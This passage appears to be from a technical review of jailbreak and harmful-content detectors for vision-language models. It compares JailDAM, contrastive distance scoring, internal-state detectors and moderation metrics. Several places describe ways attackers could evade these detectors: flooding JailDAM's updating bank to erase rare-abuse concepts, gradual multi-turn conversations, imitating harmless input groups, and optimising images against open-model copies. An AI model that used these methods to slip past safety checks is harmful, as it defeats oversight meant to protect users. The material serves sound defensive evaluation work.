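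Unlike the Stable Diffusion filter, JailDAM doesn't count resemblance to a forbidden concept against an input unless the input's pattern of resemblances to such concepts is rare among harmless inputs.

### A bank that changes in use

JailDAM also updates its bank while it runs. It takes a weighted sum of the concepts closest to a new input, subtracts this from the input's embedding, and stores the remainder in place of the least-used concept. The autoencoder stays the same, and its training data rarely had a high share in that position, so it should poorly reconstruct later inputs that match the new entry, which raises their scores. This would help against a new attack that many people copy, but would also raise the scores of a new kind of harmless input that many people send.

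Updating raised AUROC from 0.904 to 0.947 on one set of attacks, from 0.838 to 0.945 on a second and from 0.853 to 0.873 on a third. However, 528 of the 746 inputs in the full test set were attacks. In real traffic, harmless inputs would be far more common and could trigger many of the updates. The paper also describes the trigger inconsistently, as a strong match with some concept in the method section but a weak match with the bank in the overview. Under the overview's rule, any unfamiliar input could rewrite part of the bank.

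Anyone with an ordinary account could try to exploit this by sending many inputs that trigger updates. The system replaces the least-used concepts first, and these are likely to include those for rare kinds of abuse. How much an attacker could erase depends partly on how the system resets the usage count of a replaced entry.

### Mahalanobis distance

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, compared JailDAM with a much older way of measuring how unusual something is. The Mahalanobis distance of an embedding z from a set of examples is

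D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the examples and Σ is their covariance matrix. The distance equals the length of the whitened embedding. Betser and colleagues used this length to estimate how likely an image is.

Take embeddings with two entries, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that the entries have a correlation of 0.8 in harmless inputs. For a point (a, b), the formula becomes

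D² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab)/0.36

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both 1.41 from the average in ordinary distance, but D is √(0.4/0.36) = 1.05 for the first and √(3.6/0.36) = 3.16 for the second. D is three times as large for the second point because its entries have opposite signs, which is rare in harmless inputs even though neither entry is unusual by itself.

Estimating Σ is difficult when examples are few. Hua and colleagues had 414 harmless examples, which can vary in at most 413 independent directions. One of their encoders, FLAVA, produces embeddings with 768 entries, so the measured variance is zero in at least 355 directions and Σ has no inverse. The usual solution, which they call shrinkage, mixes Σ with a covariance that has equal variance in every direction. This gives the directions with no measured variance a small one, so even a slight difference along them can count as a large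 distance. Inputs from a new source, harmful or not, will probably differ from the examples along some of these directions.

### A simple distance beats JailDAM on its own test

Hua and colleagues followed JailDAM's test, which mixes three collections of attacks with harmless questions about images. They trained their detectors on harmless examples only and tried two scoring rules on two kinds of embedding. FLAVA is a general encoder that can represent an image and a text together. LLaVA is an open vision-language model, and the researchers used the internal state of one of its middle layers, which is the list of numbers that the layer passes on to the next. The AUROC scores were:

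| | Distance to the nearest harmless examples | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| FLAVA embeddings | 0.887 | 0.977 |
| LLaVA internal states | 0.964 | 0.994 |

The choice of scoring rule mattered as much as the choice of embedding. Switching from the nearest-neighbour rule to Mahalanobis distance raised FLAVA's score by 0.090, from below JailDAM's published 0.955 to above it. Switching from FLAVA to LLaVA raised the score by 0.077 with the nearest-neighbour rule but only 0.017 with Mahalanobis distance.

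The high scores also reflect how easy the test was. The harmless test questions came from the same collection as the harmless training questions, while every attack came from somewhere else. A detector could do well just by recognising that collection, because every unusual input in this test was also harmful.

### Unfamiliar harmless inputs

To separate the two, Hua and colleagues trained JailDAM's autoencoder on the same harmless collection. They then added two other kinds of harmless input to the test, questions about radiology images and ordinary instructions without images.

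| | Original kind of test | With unfamiliar harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |
| Share of flagged inputs that were harmful | 94.9% | 56.9% |
| Share of harmful inputs flagged | 97.6% | 94.5% |

Part of the drop from 94.9% to 56.9% comes from having more harmless inputs to flag by mistake. AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless inputs, but it fell too, so the scores also separated the two groups less well.

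The radiology questions were the main problem because their average reconstruction error (0.166) was higher than that of attacks (0.158). Familiar harmless inputs averaged 0.099. No threshold could pass most of the radiology questions and still catch most of the attacks. The text-only instructions had lower errors.

Unfamiliarity may not be the only reason for the errors on medical images. The 13 categories of harm in the JailDAM paper include health advice, so a bank built from all of them would contain concepts that resemble a radiology question. If this resemblance contributes to the errors, a different policy might reduce them, though other unfamiliar subjects could still cause false alarms.

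Hua and colleagues did not report the same test for their own one-class detectors, so the Mahalanobis score of 0.994 doesn't show that LLaVA's internal states solve the problem.

### Comparing two distances

Hua and colleagues' remedy is to measure the distance to harmful examples as well. Their contrastive score is

s(x) = (distance to the nearest harmless group) − (distance to the nearest harmful group)

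A high score means that the input is closer to known attacks than to known harmless inputs. In one version, each training dataset forms a group with its own average and covariance, and the distances are Mahalanobis distances. The other version uses the distances to the 50th-nearest harmless example and the 50th-nearest harmful one. Some invented distances show the difference from one-class scoring:

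| | To harmless examples | To harmful examples | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| Radiology question | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Attack | 6 | 2 | 4 |

A one-class detector can't separate the last two rows, since both inputs are 6 from the harmless examples. The contrastive score separates them easily.

This score approximates the likelihood ratio p(x|harmful)/p(x|harmless), which compares how probable an input is among harmful inputs and among harmless ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma proves that a detector that sets a threshold on this ratio catches at least as many harmful inputs as any other detector with the same false positive rate. A one-class detector estimates only the denominator, so it can flag a radiology question that is rare among harmless inputs, even if the question is far rarer among attacks and its ratio is therefore low.

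If each group follows a normal distribution, the logarithm of the ratio is

½(D²harmless − D²harmful) + ½ log(|Σharmless|/|Σharmful|)

The last term allows for one group being more spread out than the other. Hua and colleagues leave it out and don't square the distances. Their score can therefore rank inputs differently from the true ratio, although they describe the two as monotonically related. With equal spreads, an input at distances 3 and 1 has a contrastive score of 2 and a log ratio of 4, while an input at distances 10 and 9 has a score of 1 and a log ratio of 9.5. The unsquared version may still be the better choice in practice, because the second input is far from every example, where there is little data to support such a high ratio.

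The contrastive score also brings back the need for harmful examples. Hua and colleagues tested it on conversations that start with harmless-looking requests and gradually become harmful. It detected only 11.2% of them when the training data contained no such conversations. Performance improved greatly after 5 to 10 examples, so an operator could respond quickly to a new attack, but only after finding some instances of it.

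Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a large distance between features doesn't mean an input comes from outside the training distribution. Hua and colleagues cite this in support of their method, but Li and colleagues also find that training on outliers fails to fix this mismatch. Their criticism matters most for inputs unlike the examples in either class, whose relative distances to the two classes may have little to do with harm, and less for attacks that resemble the stored ones, where the contrastive score works as an ordinary two-class classifier.

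An attacker could also exploit the way the detector measures distance from the nearest harmless group. An attack only has to resemble one kind of harmless input, so each group the operator adds to reduce false alarms gives attackers another kind to imitate. The gradual conversations may have evaded the detector this way, and anyone who can chat with the model can attempt them.

### A harder test

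Hua and colleagues built a second test from 1,000 harmless and 900 harmful inputs, some with images and some without. The harmless inputs came from different collections than the training data, and some contained dangerous-sounding words. The harmful inputs included a type of attack that the detectors had not been trained on.

| Detector | Embedding | Harmful inputs flagged | Harmless inputs flagged | AUROC |
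|---|---|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder, trained on harmless inputs | CLIP | 70.6% | 27.1% | 0.789 |
| Two autoencoders, with a contrastive score | CLIP | 93.4% | 24.4% | 0.915 |
| Linear classifier | FLAVA | 37.6% | 18.0% | 0.617 |
| Contrastive nearest neighbours | LLaVA internal states | 94.1% | 10.1% | 0.977 |
| Contrastive Mahalanobis distance | LLaVA internal states | 97.2% | 15.2% | 0.986 |

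The first two rows are the clearest evidence for contrastive scoring. Both detectors use CLIP embeddings and the same type of autoencoder, but the second adds an autoencoder trained on harmful inputs and subtracts its error from the first autoencoder's error, which raised AUROC by 0.126. The paper labels the first row as the original JailDAM, but its description of this version mentions neither the concept bank nor the updates. The 0.789 is therefore better evidence about one-class autoencoders in general than about the full JailDAM system.

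The best detectors still flagged 10% to 15% of harmless inputs with LLaVA, and the Mahalanobis version flagged about 25% with another model, Qwen2.5-VL.

### Do internal states carry a better signal?

There are good reasons to expect the internal states of vision-language models to signal harmful intent. These models process the image and the request together, whereas CLIP encodes them separately. Many have also had safety training, which CLIP has not, so their internal states may reflect whether a request should be refused.

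To find the layers where this signal was strongest, Hua and colleagues used 100 pairs of similar requests, one harmless and one harmful. In one pair, "snipe" means finding bargains on a shopping site in one request and shooting someone in the other. The middle layers separated these pairs best. The researchers used the state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) before the model's answer. Averaging over all the tokens instead lowered AUROC for the nearest-neighbour version on LLaVA from 0.977 to 0.727, probably because the many harmless tokens diluted the signal.

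The researchers conclude from the poor results with FLAVA that access to the protected model's internal states is essential. Their results don't support such a strong claim, because the contrastive detector on CLIP reached 0.915 without that access. FLAVA's scores also fell from 0.977 on the easy test to about 0.6 on the hard one, but the researchers had changed the scoring method as well as the test. They did not report contrastive distances on FLAVA embeddings.

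The detectors on internal states also had the advantage of a small network that reduced each state from about 4,000 numbers to 256 before they measured distances. Hua and colleagues trained this network on labelled examples to keep each dataset together and push harmful and harmless inputs apart. Without it, the two contrastive detectors scored 0.961 and 0.950 on LLaVA, still above the CLIP detector's 0.915. On a third model, InternVL3, they scored 0.930 and 0.950 with the network but only 0.846 and 0.810 without it. Raw internal states were therefore better than CLIP embeddings for one model and worse for another. Training the same small network on CLIP and FLAVA embeddings would make the comparison fairer.

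### Other detectors that read internal states

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao et al., 2025) measures how close a model seems to be to refusing. The method converts the internal state at each layer into scores for the words the model might generate next. It calculates the cosine similarity between these scores and a vector that marks words such as "sorry" and "illegal", then adds up the results over the layers that respond most to unsafe requests. It needs a few examples to choose the layers but no training. Its average AUROC was 0.922, 0.903 and 0.826 on three models.

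The refusal signal tended to appear in later layers when an attack used images, and attacks were more likely to succeed when the signal appeared late. This suggests that an attacker who disguises a request well enough to prevent signs of refusal may also evade the detector.

In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors against an attack that disguises harmful content so that the model has to decode it. HiddenDetect's AUROC on this attack was 0.453 for LLaVA and 0.337 for Qwen2.5-VL, so it tended to rate the attacks as safer than harmless questions. CIDER, which compares embeddings before and after cleaning the image, averaged between 0.42 and 0.62 across five attacks on three models. The internal-state detectors usually had higher averages, but none of the older ones was reliable against every attack.

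Liang and colleagues' own detector trains a linear classifier at each layer to estimate the probability that the model represents the input as unsafe. An autoencoder trained on harmless inputs then checks whether the probabilities from all the layers look normal. The classifiers were trained on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe requests, none of them jailbreaks, so, as with HyPE, only the detector's last step is one-class. Its average AUROC across the five attacks was above 0.999 on all three models.

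The autoencoder depended crucially on the supervised step. When the researchers gave it raw internal states from all layers, AUROC fell to between 0.151 and 0.483, worse than guessing. Hua and colleagues got 0.994 from raw LLaVA states with a one-class Mahalanobis distance, though they used a single layer and an easier test. How well one-class detection works on internal states thus depends heavily on the layers, the scoring rule and the test data.

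Unfamiliar harmless inputs were a problem here too. Liang and colleagues set each threshold so that 90% of the inputs in one harmless collection would pass. On LLaVA, the threshold was 0.075, but harmless questions from another collection had an average error of 0.107, so the detector would probably flag many of them. AUROC was still 0.980 because most attacks had even higher errors. The main problem was therefore the threshold, and an operator could fix much of it by calibrating on a wider range of harmless inputs.

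Classifiers on internal states may also fail to generalise, as *False Sense of Security* (2025) argues. Hua and colleagues summarise the suspected cause as reliance on superficial wording and trigger words. Pairs like the two "snipe" requests help guard against this reliance, but Hua and colleagues used their pairs only to choose layers, not to train the detector.

### Access and cost

Reading a model's internal states requires running the model or getting its operator's cooperation. A company that builds on a commercial chatbot through an ordinary interface usually can't do either. Nian and colleagues designed JailDAM for this situation, and a contrastive detector on CLIP embeddings would also work in it.

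Detection adds little processing time for an operator that already runs the model. Hua and colleagues' detectors added 4% to 5.5% to the time LLaVA took to process an input, and they could stop an attack before the model began to answer. A filter for uploaded images that isn't part of a chatbot would need to run a vision-language model just for its internal states, which took 0.64 seconds per input on the researchers' hardware. The same approach could protect a closed chatbot by reading the states of a separate open model, but the open model might respond to an attack differently from the chatbot, and neither Hua's nor Liang's team tested this setup.

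Access can also help an attacker, who could use copies of an open model and the detector to search for an image that produces a harmful answer while keeping the model's internal states close to those of harmless inputs. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover attacks designed to manipulate internal states. These detectors' high scores were therefore measured against attacks meant to fool only the chatbot.

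## Measuring a detector before relying on it

An operator can't tell from an AUROC of 0.99 what share of flagged images will be harmful, because that also depends on how rare harmful images are. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 900 harmful images and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged images, about 8%, are harmful.

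Researchers call this share precision, and they often call the true positive rate recall. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of all inputs that are harmful, and let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates. Then

precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

The same detector has a very different precision at different base rates:

| Share of inputs that are harmful | Share of flags that are right |
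|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) raises this problem for a published system for detecting abusive accounts, which made up about 5% of the total. Accounts linked to child sexual abuse are probably orders of magnitude rarer, so a classifier would need much lower error rates to reach the same precision. In the example with 1,000 harmful images, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct.

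The effect is visible in real posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and 1,000 that its moderation service had already flagged. They judged 2.7% of the random posts and 83.7% of the flagged ones unsafe. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.5, had a precision of 0.55 on the random posts and 0.88 on the flagged ones.

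The set of posts that had looked suspicious to Bluesky produced higher precision only because it contained so few harmless posts. The published numbers imply that the model wrongly flagged about two thirds of the harmless posts in that set, compared with about 1.5% of those in the random set.

An operator can estimate precision by reviewing a sample of flagged items. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed items are scattered among all the unflagged ones. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) gives 1 in 1,000 as a typical rate of missed violations. At that rate, a reviewer would have to check about 25,000 unflagged items to find 25 misses, which is enough to estimate the miss rate with a typical error of about 20%. In the example above, the 100 missed images are about 1 in 9,900 of the unflagged ones, so the same accuracy would take nearly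 250,000 checks. Checking more of the images just below the threshold can reduce the work, if the operator corrects for the uneven sampling.

Precision and recall both matter. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found a precision of 0.837 among posts the service had flagged, but a recall of only 0.222 on a random sample. Majumdar and colleagues put the service's recall at 0.12, but their random sample had only about 27 unsafe posts, so recall figures from it are rough.

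### Why AUROC can hide the problem

AUROC doesn't change with the base rate, and it gives little weight to very low false positive rates. It is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the curve's width. A detector could catch nothing in that range and still have an AUROC of almost 0.99.

*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Shi et al., 2025) reports a milder form of this at TikTok. The team tested a video classifier on 25 new harmful trends, with up to 50 harmless videos for each harmful one. The classifier's AUROC was 0.85, but the area under its precision–recall curve, roughly its average precision across all levels of recall, was only 0.35.

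An operator needs to know the detector's operating point, which is a specific threshold and its true and false positive rates. It makes sense to first decide what false positive rate is acceptable for the service, then measure how much harm the detector catches at that rate.

### Harmful intent in language models' internal states

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, April 2026) gives the clearest example of how far a detector's AUROC can diverge from its performance at the operating point. The study covers text requests to language models, not images or joint embedding spaces, so its accuracy figures don't carry over to CLIP.

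The main tests used 12 small models from four families. Each family had a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and a version from which developers had removed the mechanism for refusing requests. For each model, Llorente-Saguer recorded the internal states produced by 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then took the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one:

w = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

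A new request's score is the dot product of its internal state with the direction w. This method had an average AUROC of 0.975. Adjusting w to rank the training requests better raised the average only to 0.982, but it raised the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false positive rate from 70.6% to 79.7%. Methods that used only harmless examples caught less than 5%.

The gap was much larger for ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.939, but it caught only 30.4% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. When the test used only harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, it caught between 15% and 31% of the harmful ones, depending on their source. Two other classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, caught 93.2% and 99.6% on the full test. These detection rates depend on only seven or eight harmless prompts, which is 1% of the 750 tested.

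The direction also depended on how Llorente-Saguer extracted the internal states. One method took the largest value of each entry across all the tokens in a request. Another took the state at the last token, after adding the usual chatbot formatting. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, not far from a right angle, yet each had an average AUROC of 0.99 on its own kind of state. Removing the last-token direction from the states lowered the last-token detector's AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40, even after refitting, but hardly affected the other detector. A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests therefore isn't necessarily the only place where the model represents harm.

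A direction can also work less well after the model is updated. When Llorente-Saguer applied the direction from the base version of Gemma 3 to the instruction-tuned version, AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the instruction-tuned version's own direction. At a 1% false positive rate, the base version's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful inputs, compared with 75.1%. An operator who looked only at AUROC might have kept the old direction after an update.

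The harmful requests were mostly direct and in English, and the study didn't test disguised ones. The results are therefore better evidence that models recognise harmful wording than that they recognise harmful intent.

### UnsafeBench and the classifiers of 2024

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) was the standard comparison of image detectors at the time. It used about 10,000 images, half real and half AI-generated, labelled with 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy. The annotators agreed only moderately. About 40% of the images were unsafe, so precision measured on this set would greatly overstate a detector's precision on ordinary uploads.

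Four of the five conventional classifiers in the study used CLIP embeddings. The fifth, NudeNet, was a separate image network. Most covered only a few of the categories, while GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, covered all of them and had the best overall F1 score, at 0.709. These are the scores for sexual images:

| Classifier | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
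| Stable Diffusion filter (CLIP) | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's detector (CLIP) | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| MultiHeaded (CLIP) | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

MultiHeaded was the exception because its developers had trained it on AI-generated images. The drop is therefore better evidence of a mismatch between training and test images than of AI-generated images being harder in general. Qu and colleagues traced some of the errors to artistic styles and grid layouts. In a small follow-up, they added these features to real unsafe images, and three classifiers trained on real images generally became less accurate as the changes grew stronger.

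A single score can also hide which kind of error a classifier makes. In detecting hateful images, the CLIP-based classifier Q16 had an F1 score of 0.533 and GPT-4V had 0.423. GPT-4V missed fewer of the hateful images (14%, compared with 31% for Q16), but it scored lower because it flagged 43% of the harmless ones.

A simple detector built on CLIP embeddings can match a much larger model on familiar images but fall behind it when the images come from a new source. Qu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP embeddings, one for each category, and fine-tuned the vision-language model LLaVA on the same images. On held-out images from UnsafeBench, the linear classifiers scored 0.859 and LLaVA 0.844. On five other datasets, the linear classifiers averaged 0.752 and LLaVA 0.836.

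### Vision-language models as moderators

GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and $20 to classify 1,000 images, which Qu and colleagues considered impractical for large collections. Newer models have weakened the argument that only small classifiers are fast enough. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to output either a short label or a label with an explanation:

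| Detector | Average accuracy on six types of unsafe image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector (CLIP) | 18% | 0.096 |
| Q16 (CLIP) | 47% | 0.562 |
| SafeVision, label only | 89% | 0.065 |
| SafeVision, with explanation | 89% | 0.313 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 5.011 |

The accuracy gap partly reflects scope. LAION's detector looks for sexual content, where it scored 85%, and four of the other five types involved weapons, violence or smoking. The figures seem to measure only how much harm a detector catches, because some classifiers scored exactly zero on types they didn't cover, which would be impossible if correctly passing harmless images raised the score. Model size isn't the only reason the times differ, since Xu and colleagues optimised their own model for speed, and Q16 took nearly six times as long as another classifier built on CLIP.

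General-purpose models can also follow a platform's written rules. On the random Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 and the open model Gemma 4 each caught 67% of the unsafe ones, Gemma 4 with a precision of 0.42. Safety models did worse. Llama Guard 4, using its own list of harms, caught 42% with a precision of 0.09. It also flagged 15% of posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, although the annotators considered none of those posts unsafe.

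Majumdar and colleagues also tried giving the models past moderation decisions as examples. When the examples were the flagged posts most similar to the new one, the models flagged too many posts. Examples close to the average embedding for each type of harm worked better, but slowed Gemma 4 to about 10 posts a minute. Resemblance to a harmful post can evidently mislead vision-language models, not just embedding filters.

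Speed and price still matter at scale. With the full written policy, Gemma 4 handled about 49 posts a minute on the researchers' hardware, so one copy would take about two weeks to process a million. Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49 for the benchmark's 4,000 posts, or up to about $12,000 per million. Specialised models can be much cheaper. *UNIVID* (2026) reports that an in-house video model caught 54.3% of violations at $180 per million videos, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 55.1% at $3,444.

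None of these studies compared a CLIP filter with a current vision-language model on the same random sample of uploads. An operator would want this comparison most, and would have to run it on their own traffic.

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok combined the two approaches. The system compares each new video's embedding with a bank of high-risk examples and drops the 97.5% of traffic that looks least risky. A fine-tuned vision-language model classifies the rest. This took 1.5% of the computation the model would need to classify everything, and the volume of automatic moderation rose by 41%.

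The researchers acknowledge that the first stage can miss harmful videos. Their main accuracy test couldn't measure how many, because it sampled only videos that the first stage had passed on.

The choice of embedding also matters. Liang and colleagues, also at TikTok, trained several encoders on the same videos and looked at the 200 results closest to known examples. With CLIP's training method, 9% to 56% of these were relevant, depending on the task. Training with labels for specific risks raised the range to 69% to 89%.

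### A test procedure

A good first test uses pairs of images that are nearly identical except for the harmful detail, because ordinary test sets often contain accidental clues. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every harmful request from one collection ended in a full stop and almost none of the harmless ones did. Until the study removed this clue, a rule based only on the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99.

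In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) built 1,510 image pairs by editing each unsafe photo just enough to make it safe. None of the vision-language models they tested exceeded 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The most common error was calling both images safe. LLaVA made more errors when its CLIP encoder gave the two images more similar embeddings.

This is partly because two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98 differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2. Their scores against a stored concept can differ by that much only if the concept points exactly along that vector. If the concept points in a random direction in 512 dimensions, the scores typically differ by 0.2/√512, or about 0.009, which can easily leave both on the same side of a threshold.

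For each pair, the builder should check whether the harmful image scores higher and whether the threshold falls between the two scores. The detector fails if it ranks many pairs the wrong way round or gives both images the same verdict. The safe images in SafetyPairs are all edited, so a detector could also learn to recognise editing. To test for this, the builder should make irrelevant edits to some harmful images too. For harm that depends on a request, the builder can follow *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, which keeps the prompt fixed and changes one part of the image, or keeps the image fixed and changes one item in the prompt.

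The next test uses harmless inputs from sources that played no part in training the detector or setting its threshold. They should include specialised material, such as medical scans, and pictures that resemble forbidden content, such as film props. The detector fails if it flags these far more often than familiar harmless images, as JailDAM did with radiology questions. Easy examples won't reveal this problem. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the leading models Bluesky's full policy, none flagged any post from the verified organisations, though the same models wrongly flagged some random posts.

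The next step is to break down the results by type of harm and by group, including the people shown, the uploaders, and the language of any text. A good average can conceal a category that the detector hardly recognises. In UnsafeBench, average F1 scores were close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.5 for hate, harassment and self-harm. For groups, the warning sign is a false positive rate several times the overall rate. A small sample can hide this. If a group has only 50 harmless test images, a true false positive rate of 2% will produce no false alarms more than a third of the time.

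The fourth step is to check the geometric assumptions separately, since a detector can do well overall while one of them fails:

| Assumption | Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness means shared meaning | Compare labelled images with each reference point | Harmful images score no higher than harmless images of the same subject |
| A score means the same thing everywhere | Measure harmless scores for each concept, modality and type of image | One threshold gives very different false positive rates |
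| Neighbours are alike | Count how often each stored example is a nearest neighbour | A few examples decide the result for many unrelated inputs |
| The embedding reflects what the image depicts | Add words or harmless surroundings to labelled images | The verdict changes although the harmful content hasn't |
| Harm occupies a region | Leave one type of harm out of the bank or training data, then test it | The detector recognises the stored types but misses the new one |

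Testing against adaptive attacks comes last, because every repair made in the earlier steps changes the detector an attacker would face. The testers should know as much as a realistic attacker could learn, including the encoder itself if it is public. They should try both to hide harmful images from the detector and to make harmless ones trigger false alarms.

Random noise is no substitute for an optimised attack when testing a detector. In UnsafeBench, the conventional classifiers kept at least 99.9% of their correct answers under noise but no more than 0.3% under one optimised attack with the same limit on pixel changes. The study averages over four kinds of perturbation, which makes the classifiers look more robust, at 29% to 51%. A detector fails this step if its true positive rate collapses under any attack that people could realistically mount. If every attack fails, the testers should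 also check that their method of searching for attacks works.

### Choosing a use that fits the error rates

False alarms are most tolerable when a detector sorts images for human review. In the example at the start of this section, reviewers would look at 10,890 images instead of a million and still see 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. A precision of 8% may be acceptable if there are enough reviewers, because they can correct the false alarms before anyone loses a post.

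The acceptable number of misses depends on what happens to the images the detector doesn't flag. If reviewers eventually see every image, a low score only delays the review. If unflagged images are published without review, nobody corrects the misses, so the operator should set the threshold low and regularly check a random sample of the unflagged images.

Suppose that an embedding filter sends 25,000 of the million images (2.5%) to a second model, including 950 of the harmful ones. If the second model has a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate, it would catch 855 harmful images and wrongly flag about 240 harmless ones, for a precision of 78%. But the harmless images that reach it are the suspicious-looking ones, and the Bluesky results suggest that its false positive rate could be much higher for those. At a 10% false positive rate, precision would be 26%.

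An embedding score can also be combined with other signals, such as a text model's score and an account's history. A flag from the detector in the example can't justify a decision alone, but it multiplies the odds of harm by 90%/1% = 90, from 1:999 to 90:999. If a second signal, also insufficient alone, is ten times as common among harmful inputs as among harmless ones, the odds rise to 900:999, a probability of 47%.

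The multiplication requires the two signals to be independent within each class, so that they make different mistakes. Two classifiers built on CLIP may misclassify the same images, so the second would add little. An operator can test this by measuring the second signal's error rates only on images that the first has flagged. When the embedding is used alongside other signals, a false positive rate of around 1% is acceptable, as is a fairly high miss rate if the other signals catch what the embedding misses.

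A detector that blocks or publishes images with no other check can tolerate very few errors. In the example, for 90% of its blocks to be correct, it would need a false positive rate of 0.01% while keeping its 90% true positive rate. Even then, it would let through 100 harmful images and block 100 harmless ones. Confirming such a low false positive rate would require reviewing about 100,000 harmless images, which would produce only about ten false alarms. None of the image tests in this section measures performance at that level. An attacker would also have only one detector to beat.

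The requirement is looser when a mistake does little harm. Someone who turns on a filter that blurs explicit pictures on their own device can reveal a wrongly blurred one with a click, and has no reason to attack the filter. A 1% false positive rate might be only a minor annoyance there.
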